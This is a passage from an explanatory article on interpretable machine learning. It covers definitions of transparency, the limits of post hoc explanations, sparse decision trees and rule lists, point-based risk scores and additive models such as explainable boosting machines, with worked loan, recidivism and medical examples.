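# Interpretable AI by Design: Transparent Models, Feature Importance and Readable Representations

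## What makes a model interpretable by design?

An AI model is interpretable by design when the parts that a person reads are the same parts that compute the output. A short list of if-then rules is the simplest example, because the rules alone determine the decision. Most of the AI in the news instead runs on millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and people who want to know why it gave a certain answer have to study it from outside with a second tool.

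Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace readable models to the expert systems of the 1950s (programs that reason with stored rules) and to the first decision trees. They date the term "explainable AI" to about 2016. The term mostly covers tools that explain an opaque model after it has been trained, and they complain that surveys keep lumping these tools together with readable models.

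### The parts of a model

A model turns inputs into an output. Each input is a feature, such as a loan applicant's income or number of late payments. In training, a computer changes the model's adjustable numbers until its outputs on past cases come close to the known answers. The loss measures how far off they still are, for instance as the share of past loans the model gets wrong. A flexible model can reach a low loss on past cases and still do badly on new applicants, because it has fit accidents in its training data, such as four applicants from the same street who all happened to default. To check for this problem, called overfitting, developers hold back some cases from training and test the model on them.

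A neural network is a model made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training changes the weights. The neurons form layers. The first layer takes in the features, the last produces the output, and those in between are called hidden because they exchange numbers only with other layers. The numbers a hidden layer produces for a given input are its hidden state, and internal numbers like these are generally called a representation. The network finally produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question with logit *z*, the formula is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means about 88%.

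Each step in a neural network is easy arithmetic, but there are too many steps to follow. By 2022, the largest networks had hundreds of billions of connections. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) explains that developers know how each neuron works and how training set the weights, but often cannot tell what a given neuron or layer contributes. Such a model is a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) adds a second kind, a model that is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could understand the model if the company published it.

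### One loan, two models

Suppose a bank decides on loans with this list:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed half of yearly income and the credit history is shorter than three years, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has asked for credit more than five times in six months, refuse.

If no rule applies, the bank approves. An applicant with no missed payments, debts at 60% of her income and a two-year history fails on the second rule. She can see that, check whether the bank has her debts right, and work out what would change the decision. A loan officer who knows something that isn't on the form, such as that she starts a better job next month, can see how it relates to the rule.

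A rival bank feeds two hundred features into a large network, which puts her risk of default just above the cut-off. To give her a reason, this bank needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces once the model is finished. One such method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs for inputs close to a single case and uses it to estimate which features mattered most there. (Another, SHAP, divides the prediction among the features.) LIME might list her debts as counting most against her, followed by her short history. That may well be right, but it describes the small linear model, and the network contains no line about debts that anyone could look up.

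Some post hoc tools instead examine the inside of a network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each of the first network's hidden states as a combination of a few units, which researchers hope people can name. The rewriting is approximate, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting error as one of the basic limits of the post hoc approach.

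### Three definitions

The loan example makes the contrast look clearer than it is. A list of four hundred rules also consists only of rules, but few people would call it readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what they meant, and he distinguished three senses of transparency.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means a person can take the inputs and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each part make sense on its own. For example, a branch of a decision tree might read "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep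 networks when Lipton wrote.

A model can have one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency without the others. A linear model with a million features has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody could work through its calculations. If its features have no plain meaning, it lacks decomposability as well. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, since a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a part that seems to make sense can mislead. In his example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age or weak immunity. Researchers still use his scheme to classify models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, counts decision trees as simulatable, but only after capping their depth.

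Rudin describes an interpretable model as one constrained to be easier to understand in its own field, and she and her co-authors repeat this in their 2021 survey. The constraints differ from field to field, so she gives no single definition for all purposes. For a table of patient records, the main constraint is usually sparsity, meaning few rules or few features, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Rudin and colleagues point out that sparsity does not suit photographs, since a classifier that looked at only three pixels would explain nothing. They therefore treat interpretability as a matter of degree, from models whose whole calculation a person can follow to models with a light constraint, such as a rule that predicted risk may never fall as debt rises.

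Gao and colleagues propose a causal test with large language models in mind, since nobody will step through such a model's whole calculation. A method counts as intrinsic if its readable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing a component directly changes the output. In the loan example, editing the second rule changes who gets a loan, but LIME's small linear model affects only the letter to the applicant.

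The test checks whether the model uses the parts that people read, which Lipton's senses leave out. It is weak on its own, because every weight in an ordinary network lies on the computing path and nobody can read those weights. Someone still has to show that the labels describe the components correctly, and that requires Lipton's decomposability or Rudin's domain experts. Some networks are harder to classify because they pass most of their information through named components and the rest through a side channel, which improves performance. Gao and colleagues still class these networks as intrinsic, but grant that they lose part of the match between explanation and computation. The size of that loss has to be measured in each case.

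### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin objects to post hoc explanations because, wherever people keep the black box, the explanation must disagree with it on some inputs. An explanation that matched the black box on every possible input would do the same job in readable form, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants is wrong for one in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is wrong.

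A stand-in model can also match another model's outputs on real data without using the same inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a stand-in model that uses race can reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use race. ProPublica lacked a faithful explanation, one that correctly predicts how the output changes when somebody changes an input or a part of the model. One test would be to change only the race on a defendant's file and see whether the score changes, but outsiders cannot do this with a secret model.

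The first half of the argument has an exact mathematical form. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same thing (its Kolmogorov complexity), and proves that any explanation simpler than the model by this measure must contain some error. But a trained network may be much larger than the shortest program equivalent to it. A network with a billion weights could in principle compute the three-rule list above. The list would then be a perfect short explanation, and the bank should use it instead of the network, as Rudin argues.

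Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in performance. They measure it by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the right outputs, and they prove, up to small terms, that

expected log perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ expected complexity of the right output given the input.

If the right-hand side is large, either the model performs badly or its full explanation is long, and a person can't read a very long explanation. The result also holds for readable models. A rule list is its own complete explanation, so no short list can generate good essays. The result matters much less for the bank, where the right output is a single yes or no. A program that prints one of two words is short whatever the applicant's file contains, so the right-hand side is tiny and the inequality rules out nothing. Suzuki and Wang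 apply the result to systems that generate text and images, and advise explaining only the behaviour that matters for the intended use.

That advice assumes that a partial explanation can be worth having, which is clearly true. The statement "With $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan" leaves out nearly everything about the network but may still be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the file again with the lower debt. Rudin's argument does not apply to such a statement, because it is not meant to replace the model. She does object that the smallest change that flips the decision may differ from person to person, and that the statement does not help a loan officer weigh facts from outside the file.

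Fleisher defends even explanations that are partly false. Scientists understand the world through idealised models that they know are wrong in some respects, and he argues that LIME's small linear model can serve as a similar idealisation of the network. The comparison is fair, but it supports using LIME only if the falsehoods are harmless. *SIDEs* (2024) compares the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution which, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Both models distort reality, but the Dutch distortion shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later had to remove it. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law breaks down, whereas an applicant given a LIME report usually doesn't know whether the linear model fails in her case. Rudin's argument therefore seems right about explanations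 that stand in for a model in decisions people may want to contest, but too strong about explanations in general.

### What EU law asks

Rudin and her co-authors do not want readable models everywhere (they exempt advertising, for example), and the European Union's AI Act likewise limits its design duty to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must make these systems "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it properly. Instructions for use must state, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its technical capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not name a model family. A rule list could meet it, and its wording does not exclude a network with a post hoc tool. The duty does not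 apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

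### Many good models, and three choices

Replacing a black box with a readable model makes sense only if a readable model of about the same quality exists. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that a single dataset often admits many different models that predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same murder. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. Take a class of models *F*, a reference model *f*\* (usually the best one found) and a small tolerance ε. The set is

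R = { f in F : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f\*) + ε }.

If the best model errs on 27% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that errs on 28% or less. The analyst picks both the class and the tolerance, so a dataset has no single Rashomon set.

Real loan data show how much the models in a Rashomon set can vary. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of model on 23 features of credit history from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Average test accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) to 73.8% for a readable additive model, with an eight-layer neural network at 72.2%. A single decision tree with seven end points, which took about eight seconds to compute, also reached roughly 72%. The models relied on different features,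 so the reasons given to an applicant could depend on which of two equally accurate models was used. Researchers disagree about whether most Rashomon sets contain such readable models, which would make interpretability possible without losing accuracy.

To find a readable member, a designer has to change what training looks for. Rudin and her co-authors write the task as

minimise (average loss) + C × (interpretability penalty), subject to interpretability constraints,

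where C sets how much accuracy the designer would trade for readability. Penalties and constraints can enter at three places. One is the form of the model, such as a tree, a list of rules or a sum of separate terms. Another is the choice of inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, over half of the forms will contain a mistake; a model with five inputs largely avoids this. The last is the shape of the internal representation, which matters most for images and text. A single pixel means nothing to a reader, so the designer has to build the readable parts inside the network.

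## How are decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems kept small enough to read?

A model for tables of data stays readable mainly by being sparse. A decision tree puts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, with a branch for each answer, until the case reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a prediction. A rule list is a lopsided tree in which one answer to each question leads straight to a leaf. A scoring system gives points for a few features and adds them up. Any of these models can grow far too large to read, depending largely on how the training method searches for a model.

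### How a greedy tree grows

The standard tree learner is CART, which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984. It is greedy, meaning that it picks the question that looks best at the moment and never goes back to change it. To compare questions, CART commonly uses Gini impurity, which van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, write for a leaf with *n* cases as

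n × (1 − p² − (1 − p)²),

where *p* is the share of cases in one of the two classes. The impurity is zero when all the cases belong to one class and highest when the classes are evenly mixed.

Suppose 40 of a bank's last 100 borrowers defaulted. Before any split, the impurity is 100 × (1 − 0.16 − 0.36) = 48. CART could split the borrowers by whether they had missed two or more payments. Say 40 had, of whom 28 defaulted, and 60 had not, of whom 12 defaulted. The impurity is then 40 × 0.42 + 60 × 0.32 = 36. Splitting by whether debts exceed half of yearly income might instead give two groups of 50, with 25 and 15 defaults, and an impurity of 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.42 = 46. CART therefore splits on missed payments, then repeats the search within each branch.

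A greedy method uses Gini impurity because counting errors, though simpler, would miss too many useful questions. A bank that approves everybody is wrong about 40 borrowers. After the question about debts, neither group has more defaulters than repayers, so the bank still approves everybody and is still wrong about 40. But Gini impurity falls, because the question has separated a riskier half from a safer one, which could help further down the tree.

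Greedy search fails when two features matter only in combination. Suppose a drug cures younger patients only at a low dose and older patients only at a high dose, and a trial has 100 patients in each of the four groups. Splitting by age alone leaves half the patients cured on each side, and so does splitting by dose, so neither split lowers the impurity. If the trial had two clinics, and by chance 104 of 200 patients were cured at one and 96 of 200 at the other, CART would split by clinic first. With a limit of two splits per patient, it then couldn't use both age and dose, and its predictions would be little better than chance. A tree that splits by age and then dose classifies all 400 patients correctly with four leaves.

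Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that, for any depth limit, there are datasets on which a purely greedy tree stays close to 50% accuracy while a better search comes close to 100%. Without a depth limit, CART may eventually find the pattern in such data, but only after adding unnecessary splits.

### Paying for each leaf

The alternative is to write down what a good small tree is and search for the best one. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimise

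cost = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) uses the same formula for rule lists, with the number of rules in place of the number of leaves. The designer chooses λ. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct more than 1% of the cases to be included.

Finding the best small model is hard because there are so many candidates. In one of their experiments, Angelino and colleagues had about 122 conditions from which to build rules. Because the order of rules matters, there are 122 × 121 × 120 ways to pick three conditions, about 1.8 million, and about 25 billion ways to pick five. Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every dataset as the problem grows. Branch and bound makes the search feasible in many practical cases by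 proving that whole families of candidates can't contain the best model.

CORELS, a program by Angelino and colleagues, builds rule lists from the top down. It scores each list by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule, and lower scores are better. It stores the best complete list found so far and a queue of partial lists to extend. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 30% of cases, for a score of 0.33. The next partial list in the queue has two rules, which misclassify 31.5% of all cases. Adding rules below them cannot correct these mistakes, because the first rule that fits a case determines its prediction. Every list that starts with these two rules therefore scores at least 0.315 + 0.02 = 0.335, so CORELS discards all such lists without building them. If the two rules misclassified only 30.5% of cases, the minimum would be 0.325, which is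 below 0.33. A third rule would raise the minimum to 0.335, so CORELS would need to check only the list that ends after two rules.

Other bounds let CORELS discard more lists. A rule that applies to less than a share λ of the cases can't reduce the error enough to offset the penalty for adding it. Openings that contain the same conditions in a different order cover the same people, so CORELS keeps only the best ordering. If two people have identical features but different outcomes, every list gets one of them wrong, so CORELS can add that error to the minimum in advance. Once the queue is empty, the list with the lowest combined error and penalty is certain to be the best one for the chosen λ and the available conditions, though only on the training data. CORELS usually found that list within seconds and took up to about ten minutes to prove that no other list was better.

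Trees are harder to search than lists because both branches of a split can keep growing. GOSDT, a program by Lin and colleagues, treats each group of cases that could reach some point in a tree as a separate problem. For each problem, it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best possible objective, which is the error plus λ for each leaf. The upper bound starts as the objective for stopping there with one leaf, and the lower bound starts as λ plus the errors that no tree could avoid. The objective for a split is the sum of the objectives for its two branches. If the lower bounds for a split on income add up to 0.26, and the upper bounds for a split on age add up to 0.24, the income split can't be the best and GOSDT drops it. As GOSDT solves more of the smaller problems, the bounds get closer together until they are equal at the root.

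GOSDT also saves work by identifying each problem by the cases in it. Asking about age and then income can lead to the same group of people as asking about income and then age, and GOSDT solves the problem for that group only once. A user who stops the program early gets a tree and a figure for how far it could be from the best tree.

GOSDT's main weakness is handling many features, especially numeric ones, since an income column with a thousand different values allows 999 cut-offs. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes one remedy, a version of GOSDT that uses a larger reference model of 40 one-question trees to guide its search. On recidivism and credit data, this version reached the same accuracy as a commercial program for optimal trees in less time.

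### Searching hard only near the top

Babbar and colleagues cut the running time further by giving up the guarantee. They found that near the leaves, the questions in the good trees that make up the Rashomon set tended to be the same ones a greedy method would produce. Careful search matters most near the root, where a bad question affects every case below it.

For a tree up to five questions deep, the program SPLIT tries all combinations of questions for the top two levels and evaluates each by completing the rest of the tree greedily. It keeps the best top two levels, discards the greedy parts, and runs GOSDT on each group of cases those levels produce. With 100 yes-or-no features, the main term in the worst-case running time falls from the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, to 100³, or a million.

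On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds while GOSDT took about 1,000, with almost no loss in performance. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, fixes one question at a time and usually finished in about a second. SPLIT can be slower than GOSDT when λ is so high that the best tree has only a few leaves, but then every method finishes in about a second.

At these speeds, a doctor who thinks a tree looks wrong can forbid a feature and see the new tree at once, which was impractical when each run took a quarter of an hour. For most purposes, being able to revise a tree this quickly seems more useful than a proof that no slightly better tree exists.

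### What does the extra search gain?

For years, researchers disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than CART's. Some reported gains of one or two percentage points, and others reported that CART predicted better. Van der Linden and colleagues reviewed the earlier comparisons and found that the two groups had mostly tested CART under different conditions. One limited CART to the same depth as the optimal tree, and the other let it grow freely.

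They then made both comparisons on 109 datasets. At equal depth, optimal trees were more accurate than CART's on new cases by 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. With no depth limit, CART did marginally better than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. These are averages, and Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the difference reached 10 points on some datasets.

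Optimal trees kept their advantage over CART even with more data. Van der Linden and colleagues generated artificial cases from a known tree with eight leaves. With more than 1,000 cases, the optimal method recovered a perfect tree with eight leaves, while CART needed eleven. When they limited CART's depth, its accuracy stayed at 98% regardless of the number of cases. On a real dataset about electricity, with ten thousand training cases for each method, an optimal tree with eight leaves performed about as well as a CART tree with over a hundred.

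The thorough search used to find optimal trees can cause overfitting, a long-standing worry, when data are scarce and the size of the tree isn't tuned. After tuning by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest), optimal trees coped with noisy data better than CART. They also predicted best when trained to minimise errors directly. Training them on Gini impurity made them significantly worse, so that measure is useful only as a workaround for greedy search.

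The comparison covers only yes-or-no predictions on datasets with at most 50 original features. Within those limits, there is fairly clear support for using an optimal tree when the tree must fit on a page, because greedy training often fails to find the best tree of that size. Optimal trees offer little benefit to someone who wants only accuracy and could use a random forest anyway.

### Three rules and a commercial score

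The best-known rule list from CORELS predicts whether a defendant will face a new criminal charge within two years. Angelino and colleagues used ProPublica's records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. In their main experiment, the list that CORELS found most often amounts to this:

1. Predict a new charge for a man aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict one for anybody aged 21 or 22 who has two or three prior offences.
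3. Otherwise, predict one for anybody with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the list predicts no new charge. Over ten rounds of training and testing, Angelino and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 66.5% for lists of this kind and 66.0% for COMPAS. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. The difference in accuracy is much smaller than the variation between rounds. Seven of the ten rounds produced essentially the list above, and the other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. Random forests, support vector machines and several other methods did no better than CORELS on these data.

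The comparison somewhat favors CORELS because it was trained on the same county's records, and COMPAS may not have been. An accuracy of 66% is also unimpressive, since about 46% of these people faced a new charge and predicting "no" for everybody would be right 54% of the time. Still, the result weakens the case for a secret model with more than 130 inputs, because nobody has shown what the extra inputs add.

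A defence lawyer can also spot the list's flaws within a minute and argue about them. It predicts a new charge for a 20-year-old man with no record, and it gives a 22-year-old with two priors the opposite prediction from a 23-year-old with the same record.

A readable list can still be unfair. Among people who faced no new charge, CORELS and COMPAS both flagged black defendants more often than white ones. CORELS did not use race, and when Angelino and colleagues added race as a possible feature, none of the best lists included it. They point out that black defendants in these data were younger on average than white defendants and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6), so any model that relies on age and criminal record would produce such a gap.

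### Points on an index card

Rules suit sharp distinctions, but people often prefer points when many small risks add up. American parole researchers used a point score in 1928, and doctors still use CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. A 78-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure has three points and a stroke risk of 5.9%, according to the table reproduced in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016).

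A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Other scoring systems come from fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights, which can make the model much worse. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 are rounded to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. This drops half the features and gives the strongest one the same weight as each of the next two.

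Ustun and Rudin's program, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the best whole-number points. It minimises the logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, plus a penalty for each feature used, and it allows only small whole numbers as points. To make the search faster, it replaces the curved loss with straight-line approximations and adds more lines as branch and bound proceeds. Like CORELS, it can prove that its answer is the best. If a hospital requires a score with at most five items and the best such score is still poor, the proof tells the hospital that the poor result comes from its requirement and not from the search.

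RiskSLIM needs specialised optimisation software and slows down on large problems. FasterRisk, by Liu and colleagues, omits the proof of optimality and finishes within minutes on a laptop. It first builds a model with few features and unrounded weights, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best partial models at each stage. Then it collects other models that use different features and fit almost as well. Finally, it tries multiplying each model's weights by different numbers before rounding them. Multiplying the weights above by three and rounding to the nearest whole number gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which keeps much more of the original pattern. The table that converts scores into risks corrects for the multiplication.

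One of its scores estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, for patients having a biopsy:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

A 65-year-old with an oval, sharply outlined lesion scores −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, which corresponds to a risk of 13.8% in Liu and colleagues' table. The table's entries fit the formula risk = 1/(1 + e^(−(score − 2)/3.27)), where 3.27 is approximately the multiplier. If a second radiologist calls the margin spiky, the score rises to 3 and the risk to 57.6%, so the margin is the obvious finding to check again. On held-out patients the score had an AUC of 0.853, meaning a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 85% of the time.

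FasterRisk found another score on the same data with an AUC of 0.859. It doesn't use oval shape and gives an extra point from age 45. The same 65-year-old then gets −5 + 1 + 3 = −1 point and a risk of 21.9%. Both scores are easy to read and rank patients about equally well, but one risk estimate is more than 1.5 times the other, and a doctor who sees only one score can't know that.

### A seizure score in intensive care

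RiskSLIM's main success in hospitals is 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Ustun and Rudin describe the work behind it as a collaboration with Massachusetts General Hospital. Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so staff can detect them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites a meta-analysis of over 20,000 adults in which continuous EEG detected such seizures in 17.9%. But continuous EEG is expensive, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* points out that where equipment is scarce, monitoring one patient for a long time may prevent another from being monitored.

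The 2HELPS2B score helps staff decide which patients need continuous EEG recording. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes its six items, which are a history of seizures and five patterns in the EEG. Staff add the points for the items present, and a higher total means a greater probability of seizures. Researchers have validated the score in critically ill patients and in people with acute brain injuries. More recently, one study applied it to short routine recordings, for hospitals that can't offer continuous ones, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examined whether it is also related to recovery and death in hospital.

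Validation of this kind shows that the score can identify patients at risk, but not that using it improves their outcomes. In a Swiss trial of 364 patients, continuous EEG detected more abnormal activity than two 20-minute recordings, but mortality after six months was about the same in both groups. Anyone can do the score's arithmetic, but somebody must first recognise the five patterns in the EEG, which takes most of the expertise.

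### Readable by type?

Later experiments support Lipton's objection to calling trees inherently interpretable. When van der Linden and colleagues ran CART on large datasets without a depth limit, some of its trees grew to tens of thousands of nodes. User studies cited by Babbar and colleagues found that trees with fewer leaves are easier to understand. One also found that, for a given number of leaves, people preferred deep trees to shallow ones, which suggests limiting the number of leaves rather than the depth.

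*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that small trees can mislead too. Some of the answers on the path to a leaf may be irrelevant to the prediction, so listing them all, which is the obvious way to explain it, can give a misleading reason. Suppose a tree refuses applicants who missed two or more payments, then refuses any others whose debts exceed half of their income, and approves the rest. An applicant with a clean record and high debts gets this reason: "You missed fewer than two payments and your debts exceed half of your income." This presents her good record as part of the reason for refusal, although the tree refuses everyone with such debts, whatever their payment record.

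No smaller tree could express this policy, so the redundancy doesn't come from careless training. The recidivism list has the same problem. A man of 40 with five priors reaches the last rule only because the two rules about young people don't apply to him, but his priors alone are enough for the prediction. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by the same authors, tabulates this redundancy for many datasets and two tree-learning programs.

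The remedy is to prune the stated reason and leave the tree unchanged. A program removes one condition from the list of those on the path and checks whether the remaining conditions could lead to a leaf with a different prediction. If they could, it puts the condition back. It then does the same for each of the other conditions. In the final reason, removing any condition would allow a different prediction. For one of the two learning programs, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva needed an average of 0.06 seconds per tree. With a tree of eight leaves, a careful reader could do the same on paper. The objection therefore does not count against small trees, but anyone who gives reasons to applicants or patients should prune those reasons first.

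The type of model does affect how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about the model's behaviour. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that, under standard assumptions, the questions it studies are strictly easier for a class of models that includes decision trees than for neural networks with several layers. It also finds support for the same conclusion about linear models, the family that includes point scores. These results concern how a computer's work grows with the size of the model, so a computer can still check a tree with ten thousand leaves, even though the tree is too large for people to read.

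## How do additive models show the effect of each feature?

Point scores suit yes-or-no findings, but some measurements are dangerous at both ends of their range. Body temperatures of 33 °C and 41 °C are both bad signs, for example, and a fixed number of points per degree can't express that. An additive model also adds up one contribution per feature, but it takes each contribution from a curve, which can rise at both ends.

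### From weights to curves

Linear regression, the simplest additive model, predicts with

F(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ.

Each weight in a linear regression is the change in the output when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. This makes linear regression one of the easiest models to interpret, as Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*. But because the weight is fixed, an extra year of age must have the same effect on the output at 30 as at 80.

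In 1986 the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani replaced the weights with curves. Their generalized additive model, or GAM, is

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ),

where f₀ is a constant and each fᵢ is a curve that depends on one feature. For a yes-or-no question, F is a logit, which converts to a probability in the same way as a neural network's. Developers usually shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data. A value above zero then raises the prediction compared with the average case. Rudin and colleagues point out that GAMs include all linear models, which in turn include scoring systems.

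Some effects don't fit into separate curves. Among pneumonia patients without cancer, the risk of death rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms for selected pairs of features:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

People can still read a term that combines two features as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the size of the effect.

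The pneumonia example comes from a model that Caruana, Lou and colleagues built in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). About one patient in ten died, so the constant is about −2.20. The age curve gives −0.27 to patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If all other terms cancel out, an 86-year-old with such a fever gets −2.20 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which is a 30% risk of death. The same sum gives these risks for other patients:

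| Age | No fever | Fever above 41.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8% | 19% |
| 86 | 14% | 30% |

The fever adds the same amount to both patients' logits, but it raises the younger patient's risk by 11 percentage points and the older patient's by 16. The curves add up on the logit scale, so a reader can't treat their values as percentage-point changes in risk.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

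The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a popular program for training GAMs. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *InterpretML*, a free software package from Microsoft. Boosting builds a model from many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. Ordinary boosting lets a tree combine several features, which mixes their effects, but in the first stage of training an EBM, each tree may use only one.

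Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay, and the average is six. The program sorts the values of each feature into bins and sets every curve to zero, so it predicts six days for everybody. It starts with age and looks for the cut-off that most reduces the error. Say the best cut-off is 70, with patients over 70 staying two days longer than predicted on average and the rest staying one day less. The program adds only a small fraction of this correction, and that fraction is called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.04, the age curve goes up by 0.08 days above 70 and down by 0.04 below it. The program then recalculates the errors and makes a small correction to the blood pressure curve.

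After the last feature, the program returns to age, where the best cut-off may now be 50. Over many rounds, the corrections build up into a curve made of small steps. Training stops when the error on held-out cases no longer falls. The program repeats this process on different random parts of the data and averages the results. The variation between runs gives error bars for each curve. Each finished curve is a lookup table, so a prediction takes only a few lookups and a sum.

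The rotation and the low learning rate matter most when features overlap. Suppose two columns record the same yes-or-no fact. At a learning rate of 1, training would assign the whole effect to whichever column came first. At 0.04, it assigns each column a small share in turn, and they end up with about 51% and 49% of the effect. Nori and colleagues therefore say that the order of the features doesn't matter. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) adds that the procedure limits the effects of correlation between features but does not remove them.

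The current software no longer uses pure rotation by default. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, since February 2024 the default settings have included extra smoothing and greedy steps, which update the features that seem most useful at that point. These changes can improve accuracy but can also alter the curves. Users can restore pure rotation by setting one parameter to zero.

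The program adds pairs of features only after it has finished the single-feature curves. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, too many to model fully, so Lou and colleagues devised a quick test called FAST. For each pair, FAST cuts each feature once, dividing the patients into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It tries all possible cuts and records the largest reduction in error. The pairs with the largest reductions go into the model. Caruana and colleagues used ten pairs for pneumonia, a number they chose by cross-validation.

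### Separating pairs from single effects

A pair term can also hide effects that belong in the single curves. Suppose a model adds one point of risk for people who both smoke and work with asbestos, and nothing for anyone else. It could store this entirely in the pair term and leave both single curves flat. A reader who looked only at the curves would conclude that neither smoking nor asbestos matters. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that the same model can be written in other ways. If the four possible groups are equally large, two of them are:

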